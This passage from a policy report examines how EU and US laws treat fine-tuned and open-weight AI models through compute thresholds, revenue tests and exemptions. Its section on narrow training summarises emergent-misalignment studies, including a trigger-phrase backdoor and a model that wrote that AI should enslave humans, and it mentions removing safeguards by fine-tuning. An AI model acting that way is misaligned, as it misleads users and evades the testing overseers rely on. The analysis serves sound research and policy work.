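which is 50,000 times below the line. The number of parameters appears in both calculations and cancels out, so for a model of this kind the rule is really about the amount of training text. The team would have to train on more than a third as many tokens as the company did, or 5 trillion. The Commission chose a relative threshold for this reason, so that the rule would treat people who modify large and small models alike.

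Many developers don't publish their training compute. A modifier who cannot be expected to know the figure, and cannot estimate it, uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. These fallbacks are usually stricter than the ordinary rule, because most models in each category used more compute than the minimum. If the team in the example knew nothing about how the company had trained the model, its cutoff would be 63 times lower, but its fine-tuning would still be about 800 times below that cutoff.

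The table converts these amounts into money at a rental price of $3 an hour for an Nvidia H100 processor, which the Commission assumes runs at half its peak speed.

| Training run | Operations | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 24 | $71 |
| Fallback line for an ordinary model | 3.3 × 10²² | 18,700 | $56,000 |
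| One-third line for the 70-billion-parameter model | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 million | $3.5 million |
| Fallback line for a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 million | $5.6 million |

A startup could afford to cross the lowest of these thresholds. It might also cross the ordinary one-third threshold if it continued training a very small model. One of the Commission's eight examples is a model with 2.5 billion parameters that took 1.8 × 10²³ operations to train, and adding a third to that would cost about $100,000. But few small companies spend that much on training, and few hobbyists or academic groups would come close. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls it "primarily forward-looking". In its *General FAQ*, it tells developers that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

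### What the new provider would have to do

If a startup's changes to an ordinary model exceed the one-third threshold, it must document those changes and the new training data for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the data it added. A startup based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. These duties cover only the modification, so the startup doesn't have to document the original company's work. It also doesn't have to test whether the modification made the model more dangerous, and nobody outside the startup has to examine the model before release.

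The duties are much heavier if the original model poses systemic risk, because the law then treats the modified version as posing it too. The startup must notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It still does not need permission to release the model. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and require the startup to change or recall the model. It can also fine the startup up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers might well make a company more careful before release, though a recall would come too late for open weights that people had already downloaded.

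The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a team that stays below the one-third threshold faces little legal risk unless a court or the Commission departs from them.

### Research and open-source exemptions

The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model reaches the market. A doctoral student can therefore train a model with any amount of compute and experiment on it in the laboratory without becoming a provider. It is less clear whether the student becomes a provider by uploading the weights for anyone to use. The research exemption may no longer cover the model, but the Act's definition of supplying a model requires "a commercial activity", which a university project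 might not be. Releasing the model for free does not settle the question, because companies also give models away for commercial reasons.

During the public consultation, the Commission's list of reference models included several trained with fewer than 10²³ operations. Academic groups and research nonprofits had trained these models purely for research, and the Commission did not think the Act should cover such models. It therefore dropped them from the list and changed the threshold to 10²³ operations.

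A separate exemption covers open-source models that do not pose systemic risk. Their providers do not have to appoint an EU representative or write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's structure and use, charge nothing, and choose a licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model.

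Under these conditions, an academic group that allows only research or non-commercial use loses the exemption, even if it chose that licence to limit misuse. The Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions in a licence and checks on who downloads the model. But it treats collecting users' personal data as a form of payment unless the data serve only to keep the model secure. A developer could therefore use Hugging Face's gating to screen downloaders and keep the exemption, but would lose it by adding their email addresses to a marketing list.

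The Commission reasons that an open model is already transparent because anyone can inspect its weights. But the documentation that open-source providers may skip includes the model's evaluation results, which nobody can learn by inspecting the weights. The exemption therefore removes a duty to record information that few open developers provide voluntarily, as Chakraborti and colleagues' scan of Hugging Face showed.

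### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to give organisations more time to meet the requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the changes took effect on July 27 and did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The one-third rule is in the guidelines, not the Act, and the Commission does not seem to have revised it.

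The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have pursued any downstream modifier so far.

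### Why regulators count compute

A regulator needs a test that developers can apply before they have a finished model. Compute suits this because developers have to plan and pay for it in advance. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, regulators can also verify the amount afterwards, and models trained with more compute generally perform better. Evaluating dangerous abilities would measure the risk more directly, but experts would have to design the tests, keep them up to date and run them on each model. A hobbyist can quickly work out, without expert help, that fine-tuning on 100 million tokens is far below the one-third threshold.

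The article also argues that thresholds let regulators concentrate on the most powerful models without burdening small companies, universities and individuals. This argument is strong for models trained from scratch, since no hobbyist can pay for 10²⁵ operations, but weaker for modifications, because a modifier's spending doesn't reflect the capabilities the original developer paid for.

Even for new models, the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. The article cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. After three years, or four doublings, a developer could match a model that had needed 10²⁵ operations with about 6 × 10²³. The Commission can adjust the Act's systemic-risk threshold and is looking for other measures, such as benchmarks, to supplement compute. The article recommends using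 a threshold as a filter to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny. The one-third rule filters out nearly all modifications, and the Act provides no closer scrutiny of the ones it filters out.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Some of the best evidence that a small modification can matter comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responds to a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. When they then asked the model about other subjects, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions chosen for the main test. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave bored users dangerous suggestions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance,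 the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 percent.

The researchers also trained control models to find out what caused this. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code alone does not explain the effect. A model trained on the same insecure code, but with user requests that said it was for a computer security class, did not become misaligned either, so the apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered. A third control model, trained to comply with harmful requests, complied far more often than the insecure-code model but gave fewer misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from the loss of refusals in the "uncensored" models on Hugging Face.

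In another experiment, researchers trained a model on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the phrase and less than 0.1 percent of the time without it. A developer who tested this model without knowing the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

Later studies found the effect in other settings. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers traced it partly to patterns inside the model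 associated with toxic characters. They also found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it, so a team that notices the problem can fix it with little extra training.

If each of the 6,000 examples were 500 tokens long, training the 70-billion-parameter model on them would cost around $2 and take about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations. The one-third threshold is 1.7 million times higher than that.

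The GPT-4o experiment is limited evidence about catastrophic risk. Training on insecure code did not make the model any better at building weapons, most of its answers were still normal, and a strange remark about enslaving humanity harms nobody by itself. A defender of compute thresholds could argue from these limits, since the thresholds are meant to track what a model is able to do. But the Commission's test for modifications also covers changes in systemic risk, which depends on how a model behaves as well as on its abilities. Small runs can change specific abilities too, as Maiwald and colleagues showed when they undid their virus filter with little compute. In both cases, what the training data contained mattered far more than how much compute the training used.

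### Gaining ability with less compute

Developers can also improve a model's general ability without using compute that a threshold would count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to do this. Pistillo also co-wrote the article in favour of thresholds, and this paper aims to fix them.

One way is to fine-tune a model heavily. Pistillo and Villalobos note that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. They wanted to know how much more would count as retraining in disguise. They used a scaling law, an observed relationship between compute and a model's error in predicting text, in which the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2 percent fall in error is about the smallest they could reliably distinguish from chance, and it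 requires

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, an increase of 14.4 percent. They therefore proposed that American regulators count fine-tuning towards a compute threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training.

The same scaling law suggests that a third more compute, the EU's threshold, would multiply a model's error by roughly (4/3)^(−0.15) ≈ 0.958, reducing it by about 4 percent. Such a model would be noticeably better overall, so it is reasonable to treat it as new. But the scaling law describes general training on broad data, and an average over all kinds of text can hide a large gain on one subject. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. Lowering the threshold from a third to 15 percent would also make no difference to most small teams. In the earlier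 example, the team would still have to train on more than 2.25 trillion tokens to cross it.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, saves more. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it and similar methods can cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of up to about ten. Under the Commission's later guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to generate private training data, including data it discards, but not the compute used to train the teacher model. A team could therefore use a model trained with well over 10²⁵ operations to produce one that is officially far below that figure. The exclusion has a practical basis, because an outsider who buys answers from a closed model usually can't know how its developer trained it.

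A developer can also enlarge an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, which saves an estimated 20 to 76 percent of the compute. The guidelines partly address this by requiring developers to count the compute behind any weights they reuse when assessing whether a model poses systemic risk, but the total still excludes the compute saved.

Finally, a developer can let the finished model do more work on each question, for example by reasoning for longer or trying many answers and choosing the best. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute this way can make up for about 100 times less training compute, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU threshold does not count compute used after training. This omission matters to small teams because they can add such compute without training anything. The user who downloads a model decides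 how long it runs, and neither the provider nor the Commission will know how long that is.

### What a lower threshold would catch

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that lowering the thresholds would work if they miss too much. Puri collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given average score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri warns that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests, so the real improvement could be smaller.

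Puri then estimated how much compute someone would need to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns on the scale of real ones. Ten Nvidia V100s, older processors available second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total, would be more than enough for any campaign in the study. Puri also measured five ordinary academic and commercial uses of AI, including protein structure prediction, spam detection and transcribing customer calls. Each needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also have stopped all five ordinary uses.

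Most of these campaigns involve running a model, whereas the EU thresholds count training compute, so the comparison applies most directly to restrictions on chips. Puri also assumed that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for such campaigns, which is plausible but not fully established. Training raises the same problem, though. To cover the insecure-code experiment in the example above, the EU would have to lower its threshold from a third of the original compute to about one five-millionth. Everyone who fine-tuned a model on more than 3 million tokens, or roughly 22 novels, would then become a provider. Most of them would be adapting a model to their own language or business, and someone who wanted to cause harm could stay below the threshold by using slightly less text.

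### Judging a modification by its consequences

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a test that keeps a compute threshold but adds "consequence scanning", an organised attempt to foresee a change's possible effects. A modification could then count as substantial because it introduces a risk or worsens an existing one. They want the duties to grow with the extent of the modification and the likelihood and severity of harm.

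They borrow an engineering method called failure mode and effects analysis. The people responsible for a product list the ways it could fail, then rate how serious each failure would be, how often it might happen and how hard it would be to detect. Engineers traditionally use scales from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings. A Welsh translation model that sometimes gets a sentence wrong might score 3 × 6 × 3 = 54. The professor's model from earlier sections, trained on methods for attacking industrial control systems, might score 10 × 2 × 9 = 180. Even if both used the same amount of compute, the professor's model would get more attention under this method.

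The ratings in that example are guesses, which is the method's main weakness. If the professor thought an attack was half as likely and lowered the 2 to a 1, the score would fall to 90. A developer who wants to avoid the extra duties has an incentive to rate the risks low, and an honest one can fail to foresee the problem. Betley and colleagues did not expect their model to become broadly misaligned, so a careful discussion beforehand would probably have missed it. Asking the model a few dozen unrelated questions before and after fine-tuning would have been more useful.

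Hacker and Holweg's other proposals would help with this. They want the original developer to test its model in general conditions and the modifier to test the new version in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps a copy of the original, investigators can run both versions and find out which party introduced a fault. They also propose a database of models and modifications, and simpler procedures for small companies. These proposals would suit a hospital that adapts a model under contract with its developer, but would be harder to apply to a hobbyist who downloads open weights and never contacts the developer.

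Hacker and Holweg also argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model should count as its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A startup that might have to compensate injured customers has a good reason to test its model, even if no regulator ever reviews it. But the directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would exclude many hobbyists' models.

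Another approach is to regulate how people use models instead of how developers train them. Ansari assesses 20 ways to do this, such as monitoring requests and blocking some of them, and finds that big commercial providers already have the basic technology for 15. Most of these depend on a company running the model for its users, so they would not affect someone who runs a downloaded copy at home.

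Compute thresholds have a big advantage over all these proposals because people can tell whether the rules apply to them. If any fine-tuning run might count as substantial, a cautious student may give up a harmless project while a reckless one carries on. A workable compromise would keep the one-third line for most modifications and add a short list of changes that count at any size, which could include training a model on dangerous material that its developer had deliberately left out. The Commission's guidelines already refer to significant changes in capabilities and systemic risk, so the Commission may be able to add such a list without a new law. Requiring safety tests for ordinary models would probably take a new law, since their providers currently have to produce only paperwork. Modifiers would also need to know what the original developer had left out, and developers seldom publish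 that.

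## American laws that exempt small companies and open models

American lawmakers also use training compute to decide which developers have safety duties, but they combine it with tests of company size. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and impose their heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None of the three exempts open-weight models, but nearly everyone who adapts one falls outside the laws. The federal government's voluntary programme for testing models before release, by contrast, apparently leaves out open-weight models.

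### SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning

In 2024, California nearly adopted a stricter law, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. At $3 an hour for an Nvidia H100 running at half its peak speed, as assumed in the EU examples, 10²⁶ operations cost about $168 million.

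Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model if the run took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. A hobbyist would have been far below that threshold. At the price above, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $51 million, so the $10 million condition would have mattered only if computing became much cheaper. The EU's later one-third rule scales with the computing used to train the original model, whereas California's threshold was fixed. It equaled 30 percent of the computing for an original model that took 10²⁶ operations, close to the EU's third, but only 3 percent for one that took 10²⁷.

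SB 1047 assigned safety duties for smaller modifications to the original developer. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol that covered the risks of later modifications. It also had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon that caused mass casualties. The definition of a derivative includes what looks like a drafting mistake. A copy fine-tuned below the compute threshold counts only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes almost every modification a small team would make.

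Open-source developers objected strongly to these duties, because someone who publishes weights can't supervise what strangers do with them. The final wording partly addressed this objection by requiring developers to be able to shut down the copies they controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The duty of reasonable care remained, and it would probably have required something like the adversarial fine-tuning that OpenAI later did on gpt-oss.

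SB 1047 would also have given outsiders power over developers' decisions. It would have prohibited releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the state's attorney general could have sued a developer who went ahead. Developers would have needed an independent audit every year from 2026. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to ask customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model whether they intended to do so.

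Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later, he signed a law with the same compute threshold and much lighter duties.

### Who the three state laws cover

That law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and a "frontier developer" as the person who trained it. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

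Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When developers release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and describe how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

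A smaller frontier developer has to publish only a short report with its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It doesn't have to test whether the model is dangerous. Like a large developer, it must report serious incidents, and it must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report dangers.

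A developer does not need the state's approval to release a model and can publish its report at the same time. California's law therefore has no binding veto by the first section's standard. It relies on publicity and on fines for large companies that break the rules.

New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same definitions. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that Illinois' governor signed SB 315, the first state AI law to require independent audits, on July 6. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together set a national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

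| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status on December 5, 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Most duties start January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits start in 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Large developers only |
| University exemption | None | Academic research at accredited New York institutions | None |
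| Largest civil penalty for a large developer | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The New York entries come from the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amendments. The Illinois entries below the first row come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has met its duties under the act, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can still pass.

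Hardly any universities would need New York's university exemption, because few could spend $168 million on one training run. The exemption covers the institution, not everyone connected with it, so a professor who founds a company loses it. Universities in other states don't qualify either, even if people in New York use their models.

Most of the models in the earlier cases were trained with too little computation to fall under these laws. Training Inkling took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations by the rough estimate above, about a ninth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. To reach the threshold with the same number of active parameters, Thinking Machines would have had to train it on about 407 trillion tokens instead of 45 trillion. Training Evo 2 took about a fiftieth of the threshold.

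### How the laws treat open weights

The state laws have no exemption for open models. In all three, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to others for use, modification or copying, which fits an upload to Hugging Face. If a company with more than $500 million in revenue publishes the weights of a frontier model, it has the same duties as a competitor that keeps its model closed.

The laws may not require a second report when a company publishes the weights of a model it already offers through its own servers. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version, and the company could argue that this model is neither. But once the weights are public, the company can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model.

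Developers can give a model to outside testers without having to publish the report, because access mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. The engrossed Illinois bill extends this to access for research. This makes staged release easier, since a developer could let selected researchers look for problems before it has to publish anything. The exception would be hard to apply to a public upload, because most people who download a model want to use it.

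The definition of catastrophic risk also restricts the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied on. A developer may disregard the risk from information that the public can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". It can therefore cite a textbook but not another company's open-weight model. This makes it harder for developers to justify each release by pointing to earlier ones, at least where the danger lies in information. A developer might still argue that its model would not "materially contribute" to an attack if an equally good one was available.

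### A startup that fine-tunes a very large model

Suppose that a company publishes a model with 500 billion active parameters, which it trained on 70 trillion tokens. Training took

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (7 × 10¹³) = 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations

A startup with no revenue then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, which takes

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 3 × 10²⁰ operations

and costs about $500. Is the startup now a frontier developer?

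All three states count both the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute. The startup's version therefore totals about 2.100003 × 10²⁶ operations, which makes it a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls this cumulative compute, and a reader could easily conclude that the startup also takes over the original company's duties.

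But the duties fall on frontier developers, and whether a company is one in California also depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use" to train the model. New York's definition has the same words. The startup has used about one 330,000th of the required amount, so in both states it has made a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer, and it does not have to report to anyone.

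The engrossed Illinois text is less clear. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of such a model. Those specifications count computing power used in the original training run, so on a strict reading the startup might qualify. The more natural reading is that the person's own training must reach the threshold. Wilson Sonsini's observation that Illinois largely copied the other two laws supports this reading.

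The same ambiguity appears in a bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its version of July 22.

| Text | Does the original run count towards the model's total? | Whose compute makes someone a developer? | Is the startup covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | No, fine-tuning has its own threshold | The modifier's | No |
| SB 53 | Yes | The person's own | No |
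| RAISE Act | Yes | The person's own | No |
| SB 315, engrossed version | Yes | Unclear, probably the person's own | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes | Unclear, probably the developer's own | Probably not |

Little would change in Illinois if a court took the strict view. The startup would have to publish the short report and notify the state of serious incidents, but the civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, however, would let the government fine any frontier developer up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a startup with no revenue would want to be sure which view applies. Congress could settle the question by copying California's wording.

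The Future of Privacy Forum also concludes in its chart that neither California's law nor New York's is "scoped to apply to small developers". That is right about this startup but a little too broad, because a low-revenue company that trains its own model above 10²⁶ operations still has the lighter duties. Developers that reach only the compute threshold must publish a high-level report, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

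If the original company is large, its framework should arguably address what users such as the startup could do by fine-tuning the weights. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers foreseeable risks from a developer's deployment of its model, and deployment includes making the model available for others to modify. But the company decides how to assess these risks, and it doesn't need a framework if its revenue is under $500 million.

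### Frontier models without a frontier developer

Splitting the work between two developers creates a larger gap. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold of 10²⁶. A second company then spends about $34 million to train it further with another 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ makes the result a frontier model, but neither company has used 10²⁶ operations itself, so under the California and New York definitions nobody has to publish a report about it.

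Such a split is expensive but realistic for a well-funded startup, and it could happen without any intent to avoid the law. The EU's rules would at least cover the first company, because training its model took more than 10²⁵ operations. They would not cover the second company, because it added 22 percent, less than the one-third threshold.

New York's lawmakers originally meant the RAISE Act to cover distilled models too. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version leaves them out of the definition of frontier models. The dropped provision would have been hard to enforce, but it was one of the few that might have applied to small teams.

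### What revenue measures

The $500 million threshold came from political bargaining. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version of SB 53 set it at $100 million. The bill's author raised it to meet opponents' concerns, dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The changes also removed the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

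Revenue is a practical test because a company knows last year's sales before it starts to train a model, and large sales usually mean it can pay for lawyers and safety staff. But sales are a poor measure of what a model can do. A startup could raise $2 billion from investors and spend $170 million of it on a training run above 10²⁶ operations before selling anything. It could easily afford outside testing, but all three states would require only the short report.

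New York's threshold was originally based on spending on computing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how amendments replaced it with a revenue threshold to match California's. The original test would have covered the startup above, because spending reflects both a developer's resources and the scale of what it builds.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a developer as "large" if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The "very large" category requires $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Because a developer must meet both thresholds, the law would still not cover the startup with no sales, however much it spent.

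In the findings of SB 53, California's lawmakers wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need another law. They also required a yearly review of the three definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* asked for comments by June 2026 from academics, companies and open-source developers, among others. The department can only advise the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

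The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them would keep the law from covering more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. But if better training methods let a developer build a dangerous model with less than 10²⁶ operations, officials could not lower the thresholds to cover it.

### Federal testing and the bills in Congress

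The federal government has no general law of this kind, but a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which certain frontier developers share unreleased models with the government for national security and cybersecurity assessment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that open-weight models are exempt.

Three bills in Congress would replace this arrangement with binding rules. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release it covers, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives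 Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues consider Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte published in June. That draft would have fully exempted developers with less than $50 million in revenue and barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. By July, the revenue condition applied only to the heavier duties, so a company with no sales could count as a frontier developer if its training run was big enough.

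The July version also closes the gap in the state laws for closed models that later become open. It lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can count as a substantial modification, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had offered a model only on its own servers would then need to publish a new report before or when it put the weights online. This is a sensible way to treat openness in law because it leaves the developer free to publish but accounts for how publication changes the risk, even if the model stays the same.

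Under the July version, large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. Very large ones would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions were adequate and report to the government at least every six months. Both requirements would leave out nearly all small teams.

For small teams, the most important detail in any law that lets a regulator block models is whether a fine-tuned copy counts as a new model. Requiring approval for every altered copy of a covered model could bring the regulator thousands of applications, most of them for harmless changes. But if altered copies never needed approval, someone could add a dangerous skill to an approved model and publish the result without telling anyone. SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuned models avoided the first problem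 but not the second, because dangerous fine-tuning usually costs too little to reach it.

### The case for sparing small and open developers

Complying with a rule takes some work regardless of a company's size, and a small team has fewer people to share it. The audit that Illinois will require of large companies might occupy a few employees at Google but could stop all other work at a startup of five. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Applying the rules to those companies would also do little good if most of their models are no more dangerous than ones already online.

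The text of SB 1047 doesn't support opponents' frequent warning that it would crush hobbyists and university groups, because nobody fine-tuning on an ordinary budget would have come near 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Their better argument was that a large company that has to answer for what strangers do with its weights may stop publishing them. This would indirectly harm the students, startups and safety researchers who use those weights as a starting point, although the law placed no duty on them.

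Competition with China strengthens this argument, because the best open-weight model is already Chinese. If testing put American open models further behind, many users would download Chinese models such as Kimi instead. The United States would lose influence over the models people build on, and attackers would have roughly the same abilities as before.

Openness also lets outsiders review a model without its developer's permission. The researchers who found that fine-tuning could weaken Evo 2's safeguard didn't need the Arc Institute's approval, because the weights were public. Outsiders who study a closed model depend on the access its developer gives them. Supporters of an exemption can reasonably say that open models receive more independent scrutiny than closed ones, even without a law.

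### The case for including open models

That scrutiny comes after release, when it can inform the next developer but nobody can recall the model. Anyone can also remove the model's refusals. Testing before release is useful for any model, but for these two reasons it is most useful for open-weight models, and an exemption for them removes it.

The burden on small teams is also a weak reason to exempt open models above 10²⁶ operations. For a developer that has spent $168 million on computing, a few hundred thousand dollars for expert testing would add well under 1 percent to its costs. Exempting open models mainly helps such companies. A student who fine-tunes their models needs a different protection, which California and New York already provide by counting only the compute that a person has used.

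If the government can delay a closed model for testing but not an open one, a company in a hurry has an extra reason to publish its model's weights. Safety rules should not encourage this, because publishing weights is harder to undo than releasing a closed model. There is no evidence yet that any company has published weights to avoid a delay, and most have strong commercial reasons to keep their best models closed.

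The argument about Chinese competition is harder to answer, because American rules can't stop a foreign developer from putting a model online, and a long delay would probably do more harm than good. But it is a better argument for quick tests than for no tests, since a few weeks of checks would hardly change how far American open models trail Chinese ones.

One compromise is a safe harbour, a rule that protects developers from liability if they have taken certain steps. A developer of an open model might have to fine-tune it adversarially, have outsiders test whether it helps with weapons and hacking, and publish the results. In return, it would not be liable for what others later did with the weights. This would address the strongest objection to SB 1047, that it held developers responsible for copies they couldn't control, while still requiring the work that only the original developer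 can do well. If the required steps were too easy, the safe harbour would also protect careless developers.

### Testing as a service to small teams

Because the federal programme is voluntary, leaving open models out of it denies their developers help as well as sparing them some trouble. The government can draw on weapons experts and sensitive information that a nonprofit or startup could hardly buy. A small team that suspects its biology model is dangerous may want this kind of advice, as Stanford's toxicity researchers did when they consulted federal policymakers.

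The draft Great American AI Act included a voluntary testing programme for companies that sell foundation models, and government "testbeds" for evaluating AI systems. If such a programme also accepted free models from universities and individuals, it could give small teams an early outside opinion without requiring every student to apply for a licence. Officials would need a way to choose which models to test, perhaps starting with those trained on unusual biological or hacking data.

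California may offer a similar opportunity through CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research that SB 53 proposes and that the state would try to establish within the University of California. A group of academics, labour representatives and other experts must recommend how to choose the cluster's users and projects. CalCompute could ask applicants what they plan to release and who might misuse it, as Stanford's institute does before it awards grants, and could reserve time for teams to test finished models. This part of the law takes effect only once the legislature has set aside money for the work.

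## iGEM's safety review and whether it would work for AI models

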